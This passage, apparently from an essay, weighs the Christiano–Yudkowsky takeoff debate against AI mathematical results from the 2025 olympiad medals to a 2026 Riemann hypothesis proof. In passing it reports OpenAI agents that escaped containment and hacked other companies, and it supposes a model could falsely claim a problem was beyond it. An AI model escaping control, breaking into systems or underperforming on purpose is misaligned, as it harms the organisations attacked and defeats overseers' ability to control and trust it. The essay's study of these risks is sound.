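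Their most precise disagreement was about self-improvement. Both accepted that an AI able to turn itself into a superintelligence in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought the time needed would fall smoothly, and guessed that it might halve every year. At that rate it would take about 13 years to fall from two years to two hours, so the slower system would have become a superintelligence long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky, as Cotra summed him up, expected a threshold below which an AI left to itself would never become a superintelligence, and just above which it would do so quickly. A proof of a theorem is little evidence for either view, since it doesn't measure how well an AI improves AI without help.

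Yudkowsky said he would see evidence for Christiano's view in a four-year doubling of world output, or in a carmaker building a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels. He also said that a single AI project costing more than $50 billion should make an onlooker start to lean weakly towards Christiano, and that one costing $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano said he would see evidence for Yudkowsky's view in slow growth of the AI industry, in inventions that broke the relation between a model's size and its performance, and in AI that looked very smart while adding little value.

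Christiano also named things he thought would not happen before world output had doubled over a four-year period. One was automated researchers able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. He allowed that such things could arrive at the start of the four-year doubling instead of after it. His prediction is still a much stricter test of his position than any theorem, because it specifies the order in which two events should happen.

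Mathematics came up mainly as a possible benchmark. Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano proposed betting on how long AI would take to go from an average high-school pupil's ability to an olympiad medallist's, which he expected to be years rather than decades. Yudkowsky worried that if such times did shrink, both of them would say they had predicted it. His worry was justified, because the times have shrunk in mathematics, with only 16 months between the olympiad gold medals and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Christiano had never said they would stay long.

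### The olympiad bet

The bet grew out of an exchange of comments in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all if AI produced a run of shocking results in theorem-proving in 2023 and won an olympiad gold medal in 2024. He thought the theorem-proving algorithms of the day looked odd, as if they were missing one key trick, like the pairing of neural networks with tree search that made AlphaGo possible. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, and the chance of one by the end of 2025 at under 4%.

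Yudkowsky based his figure on a Metaculus forecast rather than on his theory of intelligence. A reader mentioned that the forecasting site put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky thought that was too low and doubled it.

Christiano, who had been at the 2008 olympiad, then looked through ten recent exams and considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. He thought it would probably miss gold on four of them and that gold would be tough but possible on another four. He could picture it getting gold on the other two. He had forgotten how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold, and he thought machines could grind through many geometry and algebra problems that require insight from a human. He still thought problems with no standard method, many of them in combinatorics, would be very hard for machines. He raised his estimate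 of the chance of an AI gold to 8% and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

Yudkowsky distrusted confident forecasts of what AI could not do within four years. In his experience, nobody could reliably rule out an advance in AI more than about two years ahead. He had once asked a group of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. AI passed it the year after the two years were up.

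Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms:

- An AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 olympiad wins a gold medal there, within the contestants' time limits. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
- Such an AI solves the hardest problem. Christiano gave this less than 4%, and Yudkowsky gave no figure. The hardest problem meant number 6, unless that was geometry, or was algebra in a year when number 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it meant number 3.
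- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, enough to double the weight of his judgement relative to Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would earn an eighth of a bit. A silver or bronze medal would earn nobody anything.

Both men therefore thought AI would probably not win gold in time. Christiano added that an onlooker could reasonably update their views by less than the stake implied, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

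He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a "hard", or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had based his slow-takeoff forecast partly on the steady growth of models. If a serious engineering effort could bring gold within reach so soon, the pace of takeoff might depend on when people chose to make such efforts, and takeoff could be abrupt.

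However, he thought a gold medal would be little evidence about whether trends can be extended, since theorem-proving had almost no trend to extend. Nor would he learn much about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had invested in this one, or about whether investors pour money into economically important uses of AI before a takeoff, since theorem-proving is not such a use. In the earlier exchange he had said that an olympiad gold could come well before any massive economic impact, and that he would be surprised only if it came within about three years. He based his low estimate on a feel for olympiad problems, and could have given a much higher one without changing his view of takeoff.

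### How the bet came out

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, to explain how he would judge it. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but would give no partial credit. The company had to finalize its system before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He also told traders that only the 2025 olympiad now mattered.

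In the same comment he conceded that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also conceded that his first reaction in 2021 had been that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". He abandoned that view within a week after reading old problems, without any new progress in AI. He attributed the mistake to overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field one knows well.

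In July the OpenAI and DeepMind models reached gold, but both failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under the terms. OpenAI's model offered no solution to it, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). Yudkowsky won on the medal, but no AI solved the hardest problem, an event to which Christiano had given 4%. The results also fit Christiano's 2021 guess that an AI good enough for gold would have only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He had suspected that Yudkowsky would give a higher figure because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump straight past human level.

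Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes on 9 December. By his rule, a gold medal won without solving the hardest problem should shift his view in the direction he had described, but by a smaller amount.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved, so the models had little chance to show something new. The bet left room for such luck, since AI had four contests to try and, as Christiano had warned in 2022, one was likely to be easy. A commenter who had sat on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, pointed out that a specialised program could have scored 35 points on the 2015 exam without coming close to solving its combinatorics problem. In 2025,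 AI also scored 35 points without solving the combinatorics problem.

The winning systems were general-purpose, which favours Yudkowsky more than the score does. Christiano had mainly worried that a conventional theorem-proving program would have a lucky year. OpenAI's winner was instead a language model, and the company credited new general training methods and heavier use of test-time compute (computing power spent while a model works on a problem). Christiano had discounted both the AlphaGo jump and, in advance, an olympiad medal because few people worked in those fields. That defence is weaker when the medal comes from the kind of model the whole industry is spending its money on.

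### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

The olympiad problems were modest compared with what AI proved in 2026. On 21 July 2025, days after the gold medals, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon but allowed that some of the obstacles might be overcome soon.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reproduces an earlier X post by Yudkowsky and says it named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. The number in the post's link encodes its date, 22 December 2024. This was almost 23 months before the proof, so Yudkowsky did not choose the threshold with hindsight. The post came three years after his discussions with Christiano and played no part in their bet.

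A threshold like this concerns how capable AI has become, so a gradualist can also think that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis is dangerous. The post would count as a prediction of fast takeoff only if it specified what should come before the proof or how quickly superintelligence should follow it, and Snider reports neither. Snider argues that the proof is a good reason to expect short timelines but no reason to think catastrophe more likely, because AI, luckily, became superhuman at research before it could act broadly on its own in the world.

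Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also uses the Riemann hypothesis, to illustrate how a harmless-sounding goal can end in disaster. In his example, a machine whose only goal is to settle the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Readers could mistake this for a still earlier warning, but the machine is already superintelligent when it starts work, so a proof cannot be a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Bostrom could have used another hard problem to make the same point.

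### Which predictions were about takeoff

A prediction tests a view of takeoff only if it is about which of two things comes first, or how long one stage lasts once another has begun. A prediction that AI will or won't do something by a given date tests timelines instead. The table sorts the predictions by which of the two they test.

| Prediction | Who made it | What it follows from | Outcome by early December 2026 |
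|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, under 8%; Yudkowsky, over 16% | Timelines | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest olympiad problem by 2025 | Christiano, under 4% | Timelines | Did not happen |
| An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not clearly on the horizon | Litt, July 2025 | Timelines | Proof came 16 months later |
| An AI good enough for gold solves all six problems | Christiano, 20% | Takeoff, weakly, as a test of jumps past human level | Five solved |
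| AI passes from beginner to better than the best humans in less and less time | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Takeoff | True of mathematics so far, but Christiano did not deny it |
| Olympiad gold can come well before massive economic impact | Christiano, 2021 | Takeoff | Consistent with events |
| Output doubles in four years before AI can do 2020's machine-learning experiments unaided | Christiano, 2021 | Takeoff | No such doubling yet; the answer depends on what AI can do unaided |
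| Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano for, Yudkowsky against | Takeoff | Undecided |
| An AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis is dangerous | Yudkowsky, 2024 | Neither | Proof found; danger disputed |

The predictions that failed most clearly were about dates. Gradualists and mathematicians who expected AI to take longer were wrong, some by a lot. But in these exchanges, neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky named a theorem that he thought AI could not prove until a slow takeoff had visibly begun.

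Christiano based his 8% estimate on the difficulty of olympiad problems, but he said in advance that losing the bet would make him think a fast takeoff considerably more likely. A gradualist who now maintains that mathematics has no bearing on takeoff is making a stronger claim than Christiano did in 2022, when the bet was about a far easier feat than the ones that followed.

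## The case that the results count against slow takeoff

Some people think the mathematics of 2026 shows that a fast takeoff is likely and may be close, which is a stronger conclusion than Christiano said he would draw from an olympiad medal. Their case consists of three arguments. Yudkowsky made one in a post on X shortly after Alpöge's announcement in November 2026. The other two, about the narrow range of human ability and about concentrated effort, appear in his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

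### From proofs to AI research

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the November post. Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should carry over to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. The proof reflects a real gain in ability, and not a lucky match between AI and one problem.
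2. The methods behind it will make AI very good at any task whose results people can definitely test.
3. Improving AI is such a task.
4. Once AI is very good at improving AI, it will become overwhelmingly capable too soon for anyone to get much warning.

In the post, Yudkowsky states the second and third premises almost in these words. He is less definite about the fourth, which makes this an argument about takeoff. He writes that the process may lead to an extinction-level threat "within the unpredictably immediate future".

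The second premise relies on how developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Lean is a nearly ideal scorer, because a proof either passes or fails. Parts of AI research have similar tests. A developer can measure whether new code runs faster, or whether a new training recipe reaches the same score with less computing power.

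Williams objects that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This may well be true, but it barely weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding. Williams himself thinks the proof resembles the kind of mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) also argues, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, that AI research has much in common with mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all fields where AI advanced greatly in the previous twelve months. He thinks the best models may be able to start recursive self-improvement within months.

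### The uranium comparison

Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so one could say the company's product isn't immediately deadly. He worries that the same production line can enrich the uranium further.

The comparison is more alarming than the percentages suggest. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment means removing the rest. The process removes most of the unwanted material early, so by the time the uranium reaches 15%, the company has done nearly nine-tenths of the separation work needed to reach 90%.

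But engineers can calculate this because they know how enrichment works and that centrifuges good enough for 15% can also reach 90%. Nobody has a similar formula connecting skill at proofs with skill at AI research. The comparison explains why Yudkowsky fears an AI that is harmless today, but it can't show that the second premise is true.

### Whether AI had picked its problems

Before November, a sceptic could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports an observation that supported this suspicion. Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, observed that almost all the most celebrated results from language models were counterexamples. He counted four, including ones to the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as well as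 one in Ramsey theory that he hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. He noted that models could also prove general statements, but that their best proofs did not match their best disproofs.

Yudkowsky replied that the suspicion had been reasonable but did not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. The result was also a proof of a statement about infinitely many zeros, so it removed the imbalance Gowers had noticed.

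Some evidence supports the claim about naming. Besides Yudkowsky's post of December 2024, Häggström cites Andrew Sutherland's remark the same year that an AI able to prove the hypothesis is "not one I'd want to meet". But when Häggström checked a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that he remembered as another example, he found that Alexander had named P versus NP, which is still open. So people had named at least two problems, and AI has solved one of them. That is still much better evidence than a success picked out afterwards from a list of thousands.

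Others have suggested that AI may have solved the problem sooner than expected because the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, granted this but answered that people should then worry that radically more efficient AI algorithms are also easier to find than they expect. This is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort from the difficulty of AI research, but it doesn't show that such algorithms are within reach. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis long before November, so they had reason to think a proof existed. AI researchers have less reason to be confident about any particular gain in efficiency, although the human brain learns language from far less text than a model does, which suggests that large gains are possible.

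### The narrow range of human ability

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare humans with other humans. On a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every mind that someone could build, the two would be almost at the same point, because their brains are of the same kind and about the same size, and differ only in details. Bostrom took up the argument in *Superintelligence*. An AI that improved steadily along this longer scale would spend years below the village idiot, apparently getting nowhere. It would then pass Einstein soon after it passed the village idiot, and observers would see a leap.

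Progress in mathematics seems to fit a fast takeoff. AI went from olympiad gold to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". By late November, the mathematician Yates thought people would look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking humans do (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

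Chess is the obvious counterexample to the claim that the range of human ability is narrow. In 1967, the program Mac Hack played in tournaments against people at the level of a club amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It would be odd for programs to take 30 years to cross a narrow range.

Comparing those 30 years with the 16 months exaggerates the contrast, however, because an olympiad gold medallist is not an amateur. A fairer starting point in chess is 1983, when the program Belle reached master level. For mathematics, a lower starting point is the language model GPT-2. In the 2019 essay that Häggström quotes, Alexander wrote that GPT-2 could not count past five without mistakes.

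| Stretch | Chess | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| From amateur or below to beyond the best human record | 1967 to 1997, 30 years | February 2019 to November 2026, under 8 years |
| From strong young competitor to beyond the best human record | 1983 to 1997, 14 years | July 2025 to November 2026, 16 months |

So AI crossed the range about four times as fast in mathematics as in chess, and the upper part about ten times as fast, even though GPT-2 started well below an amateur. The comparison is rough because nobody has rated olympiad medallists and chess masters on one scale, and because Claude had Alpöge's help.

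Someone who holds the narrow-range view can fairly reply that chess programs were special-purpose machines, which improved mainly as engineers gave them faster hardware and better rules for judging positions. Yudkowsky's claim was about general intelligence, and the systems that succeeded in mathematics were general-purpose models. But the time an AI needs to cross the human range is the width of the range divided by the speed of the AI's progress, so a short crossing could mean that the range is narrow or that progress is fast. Companies now spend far more on language models than anyone spent on chess, and we can't work out from the 16 months how much of the difference is due to that spending.

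Mathematical ability is also hard to measure on a single scale. One rating describes chess players well because they win or lose. The Algorithmic Bridge reports the objection that mathematics, unlike chess or Go, is "not one-dimensional", and quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said after an earlier result that AI was not building new branches of mathematics. An AI may therefore be far better than every human at finding proofs but worse than many at deciding what is worth proving.

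In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) answers a version of this objection from a colleague, who said that AI lacked real creativity because it had never posed a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replied that a problem takes years to become that prestigious, while the best models have been capable of independent research for less than a year. His reply shows why the colleague's test is unfair, but leaves open whether AI is good at choosing questions. That matters for takeoff because AI also needs this "research taste" to replace human AI researchers.

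### Thousands of years in a few days

Yudkowsky also pointed out in his 2008 essay that physics would allow a mind a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours. To people watching, it might seem to solve overnight a problem that had gone unsolved for centuries.

AI companies now get part of this effect by running many copies of a model at once. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents processed 130 billion tokens, or roughly 98 billion English words, in 88 hours. A person speaking at 150 words a minute would need about 11 million hours to say that many words, or some 5,400 years at 2,000 working hours a year.

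Nearly all of this came from the number of agents. Each one handled about 13 million tokens, which a person could speak in about 1,080 hours, so a single agent ran only about 12 times as fast as speech. The total of 5,400 years is also on the high side, because it counts what the agents read as well as what they wrote, and 10,000 copies of one model are likely to repeat much of each other's work. Ten thousand people who each think for six months make less progress than one person who thinks for 5,000 years, because some ideas depend on earlier ones.

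Even so, the argument has force when applied to AI research. A company with a thousand researchers needs more than five years to do 5,400 years of work. If a model could do the same work, and the company could spare the computing power, the work could be done within a working week. Outsiders would have almost nothing to observe during that week. Christiano's 2022 worry that the pace of takeoff might depend on when people chose to make a serious effort also applies here.

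The October results suggest that companies have plenty of room to concentrate further. An average result took 1 to 20 million tokens, which by the same measure equals two weeks to ten months of one person's working time, about as long as an ordinary research paper might take.

The weak point in this argument is that thinking is only part of AI research. A mathematician can check an argument by reasoning alone, but an AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Running more AI agents doesn't shorten a training run, and the agents compete with it for chips.

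### How much warning there was

The Riemann proof surprised nearly everyone, as a fast takeoff would. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Days before the proof, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't update their old estimates, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026. Claude's estimate of the chance of success in a 40-day window was 0.05%.

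In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner, the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. His reason was that AI had already narrowed the strip where the zeros could lie.

There were signs in August and again in October, and most people misjudged them. A gradualist can say that the steps came in order. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer that warnings are of little use if experts recognise them only afterwards. The forecasts were about dates, and I think the second reading of the surprise is better: the surprise counts against relying on forecasters to notice a takeoff in time, whatever its speed.

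### Gowers, Snider and the order of events

Mathematicians had begun to worry about AI before the proof. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) describes a letter that 42 mathematicians sent to the society's president in September. Green argued that mathematicians can see, without relying on company publicity, that the speed of AI development is very worrying.

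Gowers was slower to reach that view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, written five weeks before the proof, Gowers (2026) admits that climate change had worried him more until recently, and that people worried about the risk from AI had long ago answered his old arguments against it. By then he took extinction seriously, but he called himself "far too uncertain" to press a particular position. After the proof, he posted a reaction on X that Snider cites as an example of people seeing it as a bad sign for AI safety.

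Gowers's reaction is useful evidence for the first premise, because he knows how hard such theorems are and had been careful to point out what AI had not yet done. It is less useful for the other premises, which concern AI research. By October, besides the proof, he had also been influenced by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book and learning more about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

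Snider lays out the alarmed argument that AI that makes such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, so timelines are very short, takeoff may be very fast, and current alignment methods will probably fail. He accepts the first half but not the rest, because superhuman research came before broad autonomy. He adds that Claude worked hard and honestly with little supervision. He doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had falsely said the problem was beyond it. An AI like that might do the research needed to make its successors safe.

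One commenter replied that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would also be excellent at helping to start recursive self-improvement, while lasting alignment might be far harder than any theorem. Another asked how research differs from autonomy in the first place. The events of the summer also make it less clear which came first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book's publication, describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents were acting on their own months before the proof, though breaking into computers falls far short of running a business or a factory.

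Even if Snider is right that AI's research ability is running ahead of its practical autonomy, that doesn't favour a slow takeoff. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff think AI will become superhuman at research while its effects on the world are still modest, so this order is roughly what they would predict. Gradualists would expect large practical effects to come first, or at least at the same time.

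Evidence about trends bears on the first premise and on the narrow-range argument. If AI's mathematical ability had been rising at much the same rate for years, no sudden gain would be needed to explain the 16 months, and faster spending might account for the contrast with chess. The second and third premises depend on evidence about AI research, above all on whether its important questions have tests as quick and decisive as a Lean check. The argument from concentrated effort also depends on evidence about AI research, and it fails if experiments and chips hold research back more than a shortage of thinking does. The fourth premise needs both kinds of evidence, because an AI that is very good at improving AI could still take several years to do so, while the economy visibly changed.

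## The case that the results fit a slow takeoff

Gradualists think the same sixteen months look like the early part of a slow takeoff. They always expected dramatic changes before superintelligence. Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and most people were probably alarmed, a passage he and Yudkowsky later argued over. To gradualists, the early stage should look like a world where the Riemann hypothesis has been proved but shops, schools and factories run much as before.

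Some computer scientists expected something similar long before that essay. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that about twenty years ago many of them found it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would explode out of a hacker's basement without warning. They expected that AI agents would first escape containment and conspire to hack websites, and that AI would then solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. Aaronson wrote in September 2026 that these things had now happened. His account is from memory and names nobody, so it is weaker evidence than a dated forecast. It also gives gradualists little comfort, because the same people said such signs would be the time to panic.

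People who expect a fast takeoff also expect the world to look ordinary until late, so the fact that AI hasn't yet transformed the world doesn't by itself favour gradualists. It fits a slow takeoff only if there are still years for AI's large effects to arrive before superintelligence does. Gradualists therefore also point out that the results came in steps, at great expense, and from several companies at nearly the same time.

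### Steps from minor problems to famous ones

AI's mathematical results came in stages, so someone watching closely had some warning each time. AI won olympiad medals before it solved minor Erdős problems, and it solved those before it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Its work on the Riemann zeta function produced partial results in August and October and the full proof in November.

Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September that the steps had even been regular. 许's Chinese report on the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, gives his figures. Brown measures a problem by how long a human mathematician needs to solve it, and thinks the length AI can manage has grown about tenfold a year. AI went from grade-school problems that take five seconds, to a harder test with problems that take one minute, to an American school contest with ten-minute problems,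 to olympiad problems that take 100 minutes.

If the olympiad medals put AI at 100 minutes in July 2025, the same rate puts it at about 25 hours, or three working days, by September 2026. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes for far longer than that, and Brown himself had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in about 2028. AI did advance in steps, but the step to Navier–Stokes was much larger than his own rule predicted.

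The team that built the olympiad model also saw a large gap between the contest and real research breakthroughs, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the medals. The results did not arrive in a neat order, since the Navier–Stokes result came a month before hundreds of mostly less famous ones in October. Companies choose which problems to attempt and when to publish, so the apparent step-by-step progress may partly reflect those choices.

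Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that almost anything has precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. AI's early steps in mathematics are compatible with a similar threshold in AI research. They count against one version of the fast view, in which AI shows nothing remarkable until it is superintelligent, but Yudkowsky did not hold that version.

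### Money and agents

Gradualists expect big jumps mainly in neglected fields, so their case is stronger if the results came from an expensive, crowded one. The Navier–Stokes run seems to fit because it used 10,000 agents, though the run itself was fairly cheap. Leech and colleagues' rough estimate for the October results works out to $50 to $100 per million tokens. At those prices, the run's 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million to $13 million. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that a single AI project costing over $50 billion would count weakly in Christiano's favour, although a fair comparison would add the cost of developing the model.

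Other results needed far fewer resources. The average October result cost perhaps a few hundred dollars. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who has solved conjectures in combinatorics by running her own AI pipeline from a laptop.

The agents matter less than their number suggests. Brown would give them less than 10% of the credit for Navier–Stokes, because he thinks the credit belongs to a general and very strong underlying model. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he explains that running agents in parallel lets researchers use more test-time compute without waiting years for an answer. It is less efficient than one long run because no single agent has the whole context.

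In OpenAI's earlier small-scale tests, four agents finished some benchmarks in half the time that one took, at twice the total cost. If every further fourfold increase also halved the time, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast as one, so one agent would have needed 8,800 hours, or about a year, and about a hundredth of the tokens. This extrapolates a very long way from measurements on up to 16 agents, and Brown admits that nobody has good science on teams of thousands. But it suggests that the money did more to speed up the work than to increase what the agents could do.

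Patel suggested that heavy test-time compute lets researchers see what ordinary models will do a few years later. This supports the gradualists' case, though they don't usually mention it, because an expensive demonstration followed by cheap, common use is a gradual pattern that gives warning. But here the warning was only about a month, the time between the Navier–Stokes result and the October results. Most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent, although most were also easier than Navier–Stokes.

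So the argument from spending holds for the general models, into which companies had put enormous effort, and fails for the particular proofs.

### Rival laboratories

In the fast-takeoff scenario, one project finds the missing idea and soon makes its rivals' weaker systems irrelevant. Gradualists expect several projects to stay close together, because they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people. If an ability depends on these shared inputs, rivals should reach it at about the same time, as they did in several cases.

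| Result | Who reached it | How close they were | What might explain the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Same contest | The contest fixed the date |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI; Buckmaster and Alpöge, on related equations | Announcements hours apart | Same earlier research; disputed use of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | OpenAI; Anthropic | Claude had the core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release | No known link |
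| VP versus VNP, November 2026 | Anthropic; OpenAI | Proofs posted five hours apart | A company may publish when it hears of a rival |

The five-hour figure, from *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), is the time between the two companies' posts. It looks like the strongest tie in the table, but either company could have finished days or weeks earlier and held its proof back until the other was about to publish. The time between the discoveries would be better evidence, but companies seldom reveal it.

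Navier–Stokes is the weakest case. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a LessWrong thread running since that year, Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and had put all their drafts into Codex. When OpenAI told Buckmaster about its proof, he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI has denied his broader allegation about their method. Both efforts built on the same programme by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and if Buckmaster was right to worry, OpenAI's also drew on his and Alpöge's work.

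The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the gradualists' best example. Anthropic's model found its algorithm without human input and before OpenAI had published anything, so it can't have copied OpenAI's release. Two companies therefore had AI able to refute a central conjecture of computer science at roughly the same time.

Most of the famous results, however, came from only one company. Anthropic alone proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI alone produced the exotic spheres result. This may only mean that the companies attempted different problems. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes two, maybe three, laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly. That outcome is fairly close to both open competition and a single runaway project, but closer to open competition.

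Leaks may also keep the leading companies at a similar level. Christiano said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A company could end parity that depends on leaks by improving its security.

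Even a real tie between companies is weak evidence about what happens once AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one company is ten days ahead. That lead hardly matters at today's pace, but if AI made research 100 times faster, it would amount to 1,000 days of progress at today's rate, or nearly three years. Gradualists deserve some credit for expecting close competition before takeoff, but the competition may not stay close once takeoff begins.

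### Self-improvement in ordinary work

Gradualists can also point to how self-improvement has begun. As Mowshowitz notes, it does not start at a single moment. Researchers hand over some coding to AI, then some experiments, and their jobs change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats self-improvement as a gradual process, comparing the company's use of agents with the cost of human labour and tracking where its researchers spend their time, how much code they change and what experiments they run.

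Brown expects this to speed research up a great deal without a sudden leap. He thinks a threefold speed-up would be enormous, and he doesn't rule out one of only 50% or as much as tenfold. He doubts that research will become 100 times faster overnight, because many experiments have to run one after another. Lambert also thinks self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, even though AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs.

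The best outside measurement so far fits a gradual start. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic. It found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

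But METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Progress that starts gradually can still become fast if each improvement makes the next one quicker. Brown's forecasts deserve some caution because he has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. He said that one person who worked on Navier–Stokes used to feel able to predict AI twelve months ahead and now feels able to predict only three.

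### A view that fits everything

The most serious objection to the gradualist reading is that gradualists could have offered it whatever happened. They call AI's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis an early stage of a slow takeoff, but they would also have called progress slow if AI had proved nothing famous until 2040. A result supports a view only if it was more likely under that view than under the rival one, and no gradualist predicted these results.

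Yudkowsky made an early form of this complaint in 2021, when he guaranteed that after any fast takeoff someone would "nod wisely" over the systems that had foreshadowed it. Aaronson criticises a similar habit in AI sceptics, who respond to each new feat by claiming that nobody ever doubted AI could do it and then naming something else that would change their minds.

Christiano's essay also argued that progress is smooth in whatever developers are trying to improve, while other features of a technology change rapidly all the time. This leaves a possible loophole, because a gradualist could explain either a smooth trend or a jump by choosing whether to say that developers were trying to improve that feature. For mathematics, it would be hard to defend the claim that they weren't, since companies train their models on problems with checkable answers.

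Gradualists reply that their view forbids certain sequences of events:

- World output may not break Christiano's rule about doublings. He described the fast case as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year".
- Incredibly powerful AI may not arrive while all earlier AI has made little difference to the world. AI that is "merely very powerful" has to come first and have effects nearly as large.
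- AI may not become able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 unaided well before output begins its four-year doubling.

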